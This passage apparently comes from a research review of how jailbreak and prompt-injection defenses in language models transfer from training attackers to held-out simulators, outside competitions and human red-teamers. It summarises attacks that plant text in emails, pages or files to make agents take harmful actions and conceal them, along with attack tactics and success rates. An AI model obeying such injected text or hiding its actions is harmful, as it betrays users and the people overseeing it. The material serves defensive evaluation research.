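A simpler defense worked better against TAP's calendar attack. Following the retrieved text with a warning not to reveal private information cut ASR on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. With both the warning and the training, ASR was 6.2%. But the warning is difficult to use in a real product because it could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

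Gemini's 94.6% and Sol's 3.77% don't show which model was safer, because the companies measured different things. Google reports the result for the best attack it found, measured across many conversations, while OpenAI reports the average of all attempts. The companies also used different attackers and tasks.

### Held-out attackers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tried to measure transfer more directly when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by GPT-Red and other attacker models, half of them by an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra had high refusal rates, which OpenAI attributes to its safety training. However, a combined score for both halves can hide a transfer gap. A model that refused every prompt from familiar attackers and 80% of those from the held-out one would still score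 90%.

Comparisons with GPT-5.6 on this set also favor Astra. OpenAI had instructed the attackers to jailbreak its earlier models, so the prompts were particularly suited to attacking those models.

A second test used adaptive attackers that probe the model over several turns. OpenAI kept them out of training and describes them as quite different from the training attackers. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attacks. Astra did better than earlier models, whereas GPT-5.6 had shown no clear improvement on a similar test. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's reports that resistance extends to new attackers, because these attackers were both held out and adaptive. But the test doesn't cleanly measure transfer, because Astra differs from its predecessors in many ways and OpenAI may have chosen among training methods partly by their results on tests like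 this one.

OpenAI again used GPT-Red to test resistance to prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injection attempts and 99.79% of indirect ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attempts. OpenAI also continued to train against an automated attacker in the style of GPT-Red, so these scores are close to results against the same attacker used in training.

### Tests with outside attacks

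Gray Swan provided a test that didn't rely on OpenAI's own attacker. It used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's IPI Arena in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra was tested with additional safeguards switched on, so training may not account for the whole difference.

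Sol did much worse on the newer test than on the stored attacks from 2025, where it had a perfect score. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the newer test covers more kinds of task and allows more attempts. But the perfect score clearly didn't mean Sol could resist later attacks.

Astra's advantage over Sol was also much smaller in the outside test. GPT-Red succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol and 0.21% against Astra, an 18-fold reduction. In Gray Swan's test, the reduction was only about threefold. The different numbers of attempts don't explain this. If attempts were independent, GPT-Red's success rate over 15 attempts would be about 44% against Sol and 3% against Astra, still a 14-fold reduction. The scenarios also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attacker, but partial transfer would produce this pattern of a larger gain against the developer's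 own attacker than against outside attacks.

Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's tests, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate up to that point on one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks. Such a result helps rank models against the same outside attacks, but measuring how much of a model's resistance transferred would also require its score against the attackers it trained on, under the same conditions.

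## Matrices of simulated users, checked against real people

None of the attack matrices described so far includes tests against live people. Studies of ordinary users can partly fill that gap, because developers also train assistants against simulated users, and several teams have tested the trained assistants with both unfamiliar simulators and people. Their results show how well a cross-evaluation matrix built from imperfect simulators predicts how assistants perform with people.

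The users in these studies want the assistant to succeed, so the results don't measure resistance to attacks. Each row of a matrix is now an assistant, each column is a user simulator, and higher scores are better.

### Five simulators and 283 people

Suh and colleagues trained four copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, each against a different simulator. All four simulators were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first, the kind developers use most, was prompted to role-play a user with a given goal. The second took its opening message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models, and role-played the rest. The third also adopted a persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the human side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

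They fine-tuned a fifth simulator on separate WildChat conversations from a later period and used it only for testing. The table shows the average judge score out of 100, with matched pairings in bold.

| Assistant trained with | Role-play | Real openings | Personas | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, held out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-play | **88.5** | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
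| Real openings | 87.6 | **86.8** | 82.0 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Personas | 87.6 | 86.3 | **83.8** | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 87.5 | 84.8 | **82.5** | 82.8 |

The matched scores rank the four trained assistants in exactly the reverse order of the held-out scores. From the role-play assistant to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, matched scores fall from 88.5 to 82.5, while held-out scores rise from 73.0 to 82.8. A high matched score can simply reflect a cooperative simulator.

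The role-play assistant's drop from 88.5 to 72.9 overstates its failure to generalize, because the untrained assistant also did worse with the fine-tuned simulator. The role-play assistant outscored the untrained one by 20 points with its own simulator and by 12 with the fine-tuned one, so 60% of the improvement from training transferred. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator improved by 21.6 points with that simulator. When tested with each role-play assistant's own simulator, it did about as well as that assistant or slightly better.

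The difference between assistants grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer. Later messages were harder to handle, and the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind at each turn. The gap hardly changed when that assistant talked with its own simulator. A test of short conversations would have missed much of the problem.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. At least 90 people compared each pair of anonymous assistants, turn by turn:

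| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned against role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

### A correct ranking and an exaggerated gain

The matrix ranked the assistants correctly, in that people preferred the one that did best across the simulators. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because a random ordering of three assistants would be right one time in six. The study also left out the two stronger role-play assistants, so nobody knows whether people would have noticed the benefit of real openings or personas.

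The matrix was less accurate about the size of the gains. With the fine-tuned simulator, the role-play assistant had beaten the untrained one by 12 points, but people showed no clear preference between them. The better assistant's results allow a rough conversion from points to preferences. It gained 21.6 points in the matrix and won 58.1% of people's choices, 8.1 percentage points more than an even split. In proportion, a 12-point gain would produce a win rate of about 54.5%. That is close to the top of the confidence interval for the role-play assistant's win rate, so the matrix probably exaggerated its gain, though there may still be a small real benefit.

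Unrealistic simulators are one explanation, and automated scoring is another. The matrix scores appear to come from the same two judges that supplied the training reward, so every trained assistant may have learned to score well with those judges in ways that people don't value. Suh and colleagues used different judges for WildBench, a test in which the assistant writes the next response in a real conversation and judges check it against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements, the role-play assistant 53.6%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 61.5%. The role-play assistant gained about a quarter as much as the better assistant, compared with more than half as much in the matrix.

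This fits the idea that the training judges inflated the gain, but WildBench also replaced the simulated conversations with real ones, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) provides other evidence that scoring matters, because assistants rewarded by the simulator's own ratings did better on WildBench than those rewarded by an outside judge.

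The human study also covered a narrower set of tasks. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantages over the role-play assistant, 10 to 13 percentage points, in creative writing, role playing and editing. The two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Including programming tasks in the human study might have reduced the preference for the better assistant, and the role-play assistant might have some benefit outside writing that the study missed.

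The format of the study may matter too. Both assistants answered the same conversation, which continued from whichever response the participant chose, whereas in the matrix each assistant conducted a whole conversation alone. The study may therefore understate differences that build up over several turns.

### Earlier tests with restaurant systems

Two older studies compared a matrix of simulated users with real people, using dialogue systems that help users find restaurants. These systems chose among a small set of actions and were far less capable than current assistants, but the training problem was the same.

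*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) compares two user simulators, one built from hand-written rules and the other a neural network trained on recorded conversations. The researchers trained five systems with each simulator, using different random seeds. They then tested two systems from each group with people, collecting 250 conversations per system. For each group, the table shows the average success rate of all five systems when tested on the simulators, and the range for the two systems tested with people.

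| Trained with | Rule-based simulator | Neural simulator | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule-based simulator | **99.5%** | 45.5% | 88.5–90.0% |
| Neural simulator | 94.0% | **96.6%** | 91.8–93.4% |

The systems trained with rules failed more than half the time with the neural simulator but did nearly as well as the others with people. The systems again ranked in the same order with people as in simulation, but a gap of 51 points in one column shrank to about three. The gap shrank partly because the researchers gave people only requests that the system could satisfy, while some simulated requests were impossible at first and the user had to change them. The researchers also chose the better systems for the human test, and people judged success for themselves.

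Within each group, people found the system chosen for its results with the other group's simulator more successful. This supports choosing systems by their results with a simulator they weren't trained with, although the differences of about 1.5 points could easily be chance. Longer training hurt transfer. Systems trained with the neural simulator succeeded 97.3% of the time with the rule-based one after 1,000 training conversations, but 94.0% after 4,000.

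In *ConvLab-3* (2022), which crossed three simulators, the system trained with a rule-based simulator likewise did best only with that simulator.

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that tested Gemini, report a larger matrix in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. They built six simulators, trained a dialog system against each, and tested every system with all six simulators and with 100 people. Three simulators used hand-written rules to decide what to ask, and three learned this from recorded conversations. The simulators worded their messages by filling in templates, retrieving sentences that people had written, or generating new text.

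| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Mean success with the other five | Problems solved for people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated text | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
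| Learned, generated text | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Here d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The ranking by problems solved for people has a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by mean unmatched success and −0.09 with the ranking by matched success. The system with the highest matched score ranked fifth of six with people, and the system with the second-lowest matched score ranked first.

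Only about 3% of random orderings would agree with the human ranking as well as the unmatched scores did. But six systems are too few for a precise estimate, and several human scores differ by less than their margins of error of 5 to 7 points. The matrix also exaggerated differences here. The two systems trained on retrieved sentences differed by 44 points with unfamiliar simulators but by only 8 with people.

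### Why human data helped in one study and not the other

In the restaurant results, simulators that followed hand-written rules produced better systems than those that learned from human conversations, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because their learned simulators mostly followed the common paths in about 1,300 recorded conversations. The system therefore got less practice with other requests, such as asking whether there was another option, which the rules covered explicitly. Human data is useful when it exposes the assistant to behavior it will meet later, and a small collection may not do that.

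A more capable model doesn't automatically supply that variety. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their persona simulator with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, not significantly better than the original 57.7%. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help, raising the share from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. For example, their role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, whereas the fine-tuned one usually stopped when a real user would have.

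Much of the benefit may not require simulation. In another experiment, Suh and colleagues trained the assistant to write single responses to stored human conversations, with no simulator. It did about as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but WildBench suits this training because it also asks for a single response to a stored conversation. In the matrix, where each assistant had to carry on the conversation, it scored about two points lower with both fine-tuned simulators.

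Training can transfer to people even when the simulator's messages don't look human. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) trained an agent that asks questions while looking for objects. The agent succeeded on 27 of 50 tasks with a person answering and 29 of 50 with the simulator, even though the person's answers averaged 4 words and the simulator's 30. Most of the extra failures with the person occurred when a short answer didn't distinguish the target from similar objects. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant's questioning strategy also carried over to people, even though the simulator reproduced their behavior imperfectly. For example, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulator's simple model of impatience wasn't designed to capture.

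### Nine unfamiliar simulators

In *MIMESIS*, a Meta study, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to be both realistic and difficult. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, some of which came with the users' explanations of why they wrote each message. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits found in real users, including hiding the criteria they care about, gradually changing their requirements and not answering clarifying questions.

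One agent trained with this simulator, called MIMESIS, and another trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, using the same learning algorithm. Both agents were then tested across eight environments with nine user models that neither had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with all nine, with a mean of 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and was 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. Adding coaching notes based on the simulator's private reasoning raised the MIMESIS-trained agent's mean score to 31.1.

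This is good evidence that the choice of training simulator affects results with many unfamiliar simulators. But the comparison omits the untrained agent and each trained agent's results with its own training simulator, so it doesn't show how much of either agent's improvement transferred. Phan and colleagues also didn't test the trained agents with people.

Simulated users can be easier for an agent to handle than real ones. A fixed GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. Purpose-built simulators came closer, within 10.3 points of the human figure. A matrix can therefore be useful for ranking agents even when its scores greatly overestimate their success with people.

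### A smaller test with people

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, tested whether varied personas help with real users. An automated search wrote and revised instructions for simulated customers, keeping those that made the customers' behavior similar to that in human conversations, and similarly varied. In a blind test, judges labeled these simulated customers as human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did actual people. They labeled the standard simulator as human 46.5% of the time.

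The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 agent on successful conversations with the standard simulator. They trained another on the same amount of data, but mixed in conversations with the new customers. The second agent did better with four difficult simulators that neither had trained with, which played skeptical, incoherent, impatient and confused users. Its success rate was 17% higher in relative terms on retail tasks, and 8% higher on retail and airline tasks combined.

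Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which. The agent trained with varied customers completed 36.4% of tasks and the other completed 29.5%. Chopra and colleagues describe this as a 23% improvement, which in absolute terms is 6.9 percentage points. If the chats were independent and evenly split, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points, so the result is compatible with no improvement. The evidence on unwanted actions is somewhat stronger. They occurred in 10.2% of chats with the agent trained with varied customers and 18.6% with the other, a difference of nearly twice its standard error. Each person took part in several chats, which probably makes both estimates less certain.

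The results with real people point in the same direction as those with simulated users. However, the participants saw cards, updated by a language model, that suggested what to say or how to behave. They could ignore the cards, but they may still have behaved more like a simulator than ordinary customers would.

### Gains with all six simulators

*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that training with a single simulator transfers easily. The team trained agents to call restaurants and couriers for a food-delivery company and persuade them to join promotions. Each simulated user had hidden concerns, such as cost, and would accept only if the agent addressed enough of them. The team then tested the agents on the restaurant task with six different language models playing the user. Acceptance rose with all six, by an average of 15.5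 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter agent and 13.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter one.

The six simulators differed considerably in strictness. Before training, both agents had almost no success when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. But all six used the same persona profiles, instructions and scenario, so only the language model changed. The equivalent for an attacker would be to run PAIR's instructions on another model. Changing only the model is an easier test of transfer than switching from a role-playing simulator to one trained on human messages.

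Zhang and colleagues' results also conflict less with those of Suh and colleagues than they seem to. Suh and colleagues' role-play assistant likewise beat the untrained one with every simulator, by 12 to 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it. Zhang and colleagues report no conversations between their trained agents and people, so their gains could also shrink with people.

A small drop in performance can also make an agent look more robust than it is. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with strong simulated users, who gave good information, and with weak ones, who didn't. On one benchmark, performance dropped less between strong and weak users for agents trained with weak users, but only because those agents did worse with strong users.

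### Which lessons apply to attackers

The safest lesson is that a system's results with the simulator it was trained on are a poor guide to its results with people. The role-play assistant and several restaurant systems did very well with their own simulators, and their weaknesses appeared only with other users. The same can happen with hostile users, since the experiments with language models have already shown that a defender can adapt to its training attacker's habits.

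Improvement in every column should also count for less when the columns can all be wrong in the same way. All five of Suh and colleagues' simulators showed a gain for the role-play assistant that people didn't clearly notice. An attack matrix made up entirely of language models and scored by one judge could give misleading results about a defender for similar reasons.

The finding that poor scores in the matrix exaggerate problems is less likely to hold for attackers. Ordinary users often help a struggling assistant by rephrasing a request or supplying a missing detail, which may be one reason people succeeded so often with the restaurant systems that failed with the neural simulator. An attacker also rephrases after a refusal, but to make the defender fail, so human flexibility could increase the gap rather than reduce it, as it did for ordinary users.

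Average scores are also less useful against attackers, who can keep whichever attempt works. The mean over unfamiliar simulators predicted the human ranking of restaurant systems, but those researchers wanted to know how a typical conversation would go. A simulator that reproduces the most common human messages could prepare an assistant well for ordinary use and still omit the rare message an attacker is looking for.

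The result on model size may not apply to simulated attackers either. A larger role-playing model was no better as a training partner because it lacked resemblance to ordinary people, not skill. Skill does make an attacker more dangerous, so a more capable simulated attacker could still train a stronger defender, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment tentatively suggests.

Developers could copy the more successful approach and fine-tune a simulated attacker on records of human attacks, but those records would show how people attacked earlier models. Suh and colleagues warn that even with ordinary users, an assistant changed by training steers conversations into situations missing from the simulator's data, where the simulator's messages may become less realistic. Attackers would make this mismatch worse, because they have a reason to abandon the recorded tactics once a defender learns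 to resist them.

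## Human attackers

Researchers use three kinds of test to measure how well a defender resists people who want it to fail, which tests with ordinary users can't show. In a replay test, they reuse attacks that people wrote earlier, usually against other models. In a live test, they recruit people who attack the defender itself, read its replies and try again. An open competition is also live, but anyone can enter, successful attacks can win prizes, and entrants choose which models to attack and how long to keep trying. The same defender can get very different scores on the three.

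### One competition, three success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. The 464 entrants competed for a share of $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an AI agent a routine task, and the entrant wrote text that the agent would find in an email, web page or file. An attempt succeeded if the text made the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, the agent's final message also gave no sign of it. Entrants could see the conversation so far and the agent's response, and could revise their text as often as they liked, but they didn't know which model they were attacking.

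The table shows three ways to score two of the models.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Live attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
| Stored attacks that succeeded when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

The first row is low because it counts every attempt, including rough drafts and beginners' attempts. The second row is much higher because one success by anyone is enough, and even Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts.

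For the third row, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from the competition, each of which had already beaten at least one model. The replayed attacks succeeded about five times as often as live attempts against both models, even though nobody had adapted them to the model being tested. This is probably because the selection excluded failed drafts. A replay test can therefore look harsher than a live one, depending on which live success rate is used for comparison.

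The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Entrants could watch an agent respond before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

An earlier Gray Swan competition has the same ambiguity. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The researchers calculate the rate per user session instead, and report an average of 12.7%. The rate by scenario was 100%, because people got every model to break its rules in every kind of scenario they tried.

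### Skill, effort and practice

The success rate in a live competition depends on who is attacking as well as on the model. In the late 2025 competition, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, a set of nearly identical texts that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models would probably have looked safer.

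Attackers' practice on other models also matters. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition late, after entrants had spent weeks learning what worked on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

In the late 2025 competition, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. The share of scenarios with at least one success therefore depends partly on when the organizers closed the competition.

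The setup could make the rates higher or lower than in real use. Most of the models ran without private reasoning, and the organizers asked vendors to switch off extra filters, so the finished products might resist better. The entrants could also see the user's whole conversation, which real attackers rarely can. But each attack got only one turn, so no entrant could weaken an agent's resistance over a long exchange.

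### How attacks carried over between models

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the stored attacks by the model each had originally beaten and replayed every group on every model. The result is a kind of cross-evaluation matrix in which each row is a model and each column is a collection of human attacks. (They print it the other way round.)

Attacks that had worked against more resistant models transferred best to other models. The 44 attacks that people had found against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the less resistant models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern in the earlier competition and also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

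Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Selection could also explain much of the pattern, even if these attacks exploit the same kinds of weakness as others. Opus 4.5 is harder to beat, so an attack that succeeds against it is likely to work well against other models. Entrants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, which makes the models' weaknesses look more alike than they are.

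Some attacks fail in a replay by chance. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. The repeat rate was comparatively good for the Claude and GPT models, but the researchers describe even that only as 50% or more. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a model resists the attack.

The makeup of the stored set also favors resistant models. Gemini 2.5 Pro contributed 344 attacks and Opus 4.5 only 44. The 2.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 means about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them must have come from the 44 attacks it contributed. Those 44 attacks make up less than 2% of the set but produced at least about a third of the successes. A newer, more resistant model is tested mostly on attacks that beat weaker models, which is another reason not to infer much from GPT-5.6's perfect score on the set.

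Replayed attacks can still work well against models similar to the ones people attacked. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the spring competition and ran them on 19 models. One query made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries raised the rate close to 100% for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, hadn't been in the competition.

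### People and programs in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared human and automated attacks on the same defenses. The human attackers were professional testers, most of whom had attacked at least three leading models before those models were released. They tried to elicit 240 harmful HarmBench behaviors from four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B.

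One tester had 30 minutes for each behavior. If the attack only partly worked, a second tester started over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o made a final check. The researchers also ran six automated methods, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, and counted a behavior as a success if any of them elicited it.

On the three defenses where the researchers ran both human and automated attacks, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the six automated methods combined. On the fourth defense, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of behaviors. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, although their setup was different. Successful attacks took the testers 13 to 17 minutes on average.

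The defenses also ranked differently against people. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defense, but people broke CYGNET more often. A developer who used automated attacks to choose between them would have picked the one that was easier for people to break. This is a more serious problem than a gap between human and automated attacks that is the same for every defense, because a developer can allow for that.

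However, people could hold a conversation, while all six programs sent single messages. About 92% of people's successes on HarmBench took more than one message, so part of their advantage may have come from the conversation rather than from human ingenuity. The researchers wanted to include Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, but its code wasn't available yet. Programs such as X-Teaming have since become good at attacks of this kind, so the size of the gap measured in 2024 is out of date.

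The study also left out defenses trained against a particular attack, so the results wouldn't reflect overfitting. That was sensible for its purpose, but it means the results don't show whether resistance to a simulated attacker carries over to people.

A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much effort can matter. Testers attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. The testers had no technical training in the subject and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work. The testers then beat the six automated methods combined by 25.6 percentage points, or 11 of the 43 questions.

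### Stronger programs in 2025

A year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the programs a better chance by choosing or adjusting an attack for each of 12 published defenses. The title of their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, refers to the attacker's advantage of studying a finished defense before choosing what to do.

Two main kinds of program generated the attacks. In one, a language model proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and revised the attack over five rounds. Reinforcement learning updated the model between sessions, and the model was also given the original paper's description of the defense. The other was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks so far, with up to 800 queries per case. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the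 12 defenses, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

Three of the defenses involved training a model on attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every HarmBench goal against one of them, Circuit Breakers, and in every case tested against another, StruQ. The third was Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta had fine-tuned to resist injections built from templates. It can be compared with the original Llama model using the search results on 80 cases from AgentDojo. Neither the original Llama model nor GPT-5 Mini had an added defense in this test.

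| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stored template attack | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| Search attack | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Median queries to first success | 14 | 37 | 58 |

Training made Meta SecAlign seven times as resistant to the stored template but barely changed the final result against the search. It slowed the search, which could help a developer who can detect or limit repeated attempts.

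Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against an attacker who adapts. They point to image recognition, where only training that optimizes new attacks as it runs has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. They didn't test a language model trained jointly with an attacker, so their results are weaker evidence about self-play than about training on a fixed set.

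### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote injections, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and then tried again. Unlike the automated attacker that read the papers, they didn't know which defenses they might face, or whether they faced any.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the results were:

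| Attacker | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---:|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best entrant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| One run of the search | 69% |

The first row, which people usually quote, compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Pooling people's attempts can produce a large difference by itself. If each person had a 10% chance of solving a scenario, at least one of 50 people working independently would solve it 99.5% of the time. Four runs of the search would similarly raise its success rate from 69% to 99% if the runs were independent and the scenarios equally hard. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are much harder than others. Still, Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a lot between runs, and they expect repeating the search to help considerably.

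Comparing the search with individual entrants is fairer, and the gap is much smaller. The best entrant led the search by about two scenarios out of 29. Only three people tried all 29, and the search beat the other two. Unlike the program, they probably didn't spend equal effort on every scenario, so even this comparison is rough.

The competition's success rates per attempt are a poor measure of how well a defense works. Entrants attacked several models with and without each of five defenses. In 17 of the 30 model-defense pairs, attempts succeeded more often with the defense than without it. For example, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organizers added PromptGuard, a filter that tries to detect injections.

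A filter that only blocks text shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the success rate was more likely higher because different people made the attempts or the same people had more practice by then. The prizes may also have contributed. The shortest working attack on each challenge earned $200, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each one that worked raised the rate.

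### A trained defender facing people

People also attacked Meta SecAlign live in the late 2025 competition. The researchers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, including 217 against Meta SecAlign, which must have come from at least 25 scenarios. The model can't process images, so it could be tested on at most 33 scenarios. People therefore succeeded in at least three quarters of them.

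A defender that stopped 95% of stored template attacks on AgentDojo failed against people in most scenarios of a different test. This is good evidence that resisting the style of attack it was trained on didn't protect it from people. The result doesn't measure how much the training helped, because the original Llama 3.3 70B wasn't in the competition and might have done worse.

The competition's most resistant models may also have trained against simulated attackers. Wallace and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate in the competition was 1.0%, as an example of reinforcement learning against attacks from people, prompted models or real use. But if the model's training included human attacks, the competition didn't test it against a new kind of attacker. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare it with a copy trained without such attacks.

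OpenAI's entries don't help either, because the newest of them, GPT-5.1, came before the company began training its models on GPT-Red's attacks.

### GPT-Red finds more attacks than people

In the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for people. This is the strongest evidence against treating people as the hardest test. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote one attack without access to the defender, and did better when it could test its drafts.

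Wallace and colleagues describe the human figure as an average, and it can't be the share of scenarios in which people, as a group, beat the model. The competition's stored set includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or about a third, even though it only joined the competition halfway through.

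Both GPT-Red and the entrants could test drafts on the defender before submitting an attack, but GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's earlier models. A company can, however, train its own attacker in the same way before testing a new model. GPT-Red is clearly a better attacker than a typical entrant in these scenarios and is probably cheaper to run again, but it may not beat several hundred people working in parallel.

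Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The test couldn't have shown this because the organizers had already chosen the agent's task, the harmful goal and the exact place where the attacker could insert text. In a real attack, someone has to find a place to insert text first.

### A harder test or a different one

Per attempt, people no longer seem to be a harder test than automated attackers. In 2024, they easily beat programs limited to single messages. In 2025, the best individual did only slightly better than one run of an automated search. By 2026, a program trained to attack succeeded much more often than people did on average. Large groups of people are still formidable, mainly because they try so many different attacks.

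For transfer, whether people attack differently from GPT-Red matters more than whether they are stronger attackers. A defender trained against GPT-Red has practiced on the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use, so a weaker attacker using other kinds could still succeed.

Some evidence suggests that automated and human attackers share tactics. One of GPT-Red's most effective tactics imitates the defender's reasoning. Wallace and colleagues describe it as independently novel when GPT-Red found it, but Zou and colleagues had already listed it among the common tactics of human entrants in spring 2025. In the late 2025 competition, it had the highest success rate of the 27 tactics that Dziemian and colleagues identified. Nasr and colleagues took a quick look at the many tactics their search tried and noticed none that was completely new. Training against a good automated attacker should therefore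 cover at least some of the tactics people use.

This overlap is easier to see than its limits, because researchers can check whether a program found a known human tactic but can't list the human tactics that no one has tried yet. How well a tactic works also depends on the type of agent. In the late 2025 competition, the three most successful tactics against coding agents were mostly different from those against agents using other tools.

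The 2024 study by Li, Han and colleagues offers some evidence of real differences between human and automated attacks. Besides the reversal between CYGNET and RR, it found that some kinds of harmful request, such as harassment, were harder for the automated attacks than for people. Those automated attacks were much weaker than current ones, so the differences may have shrunk.

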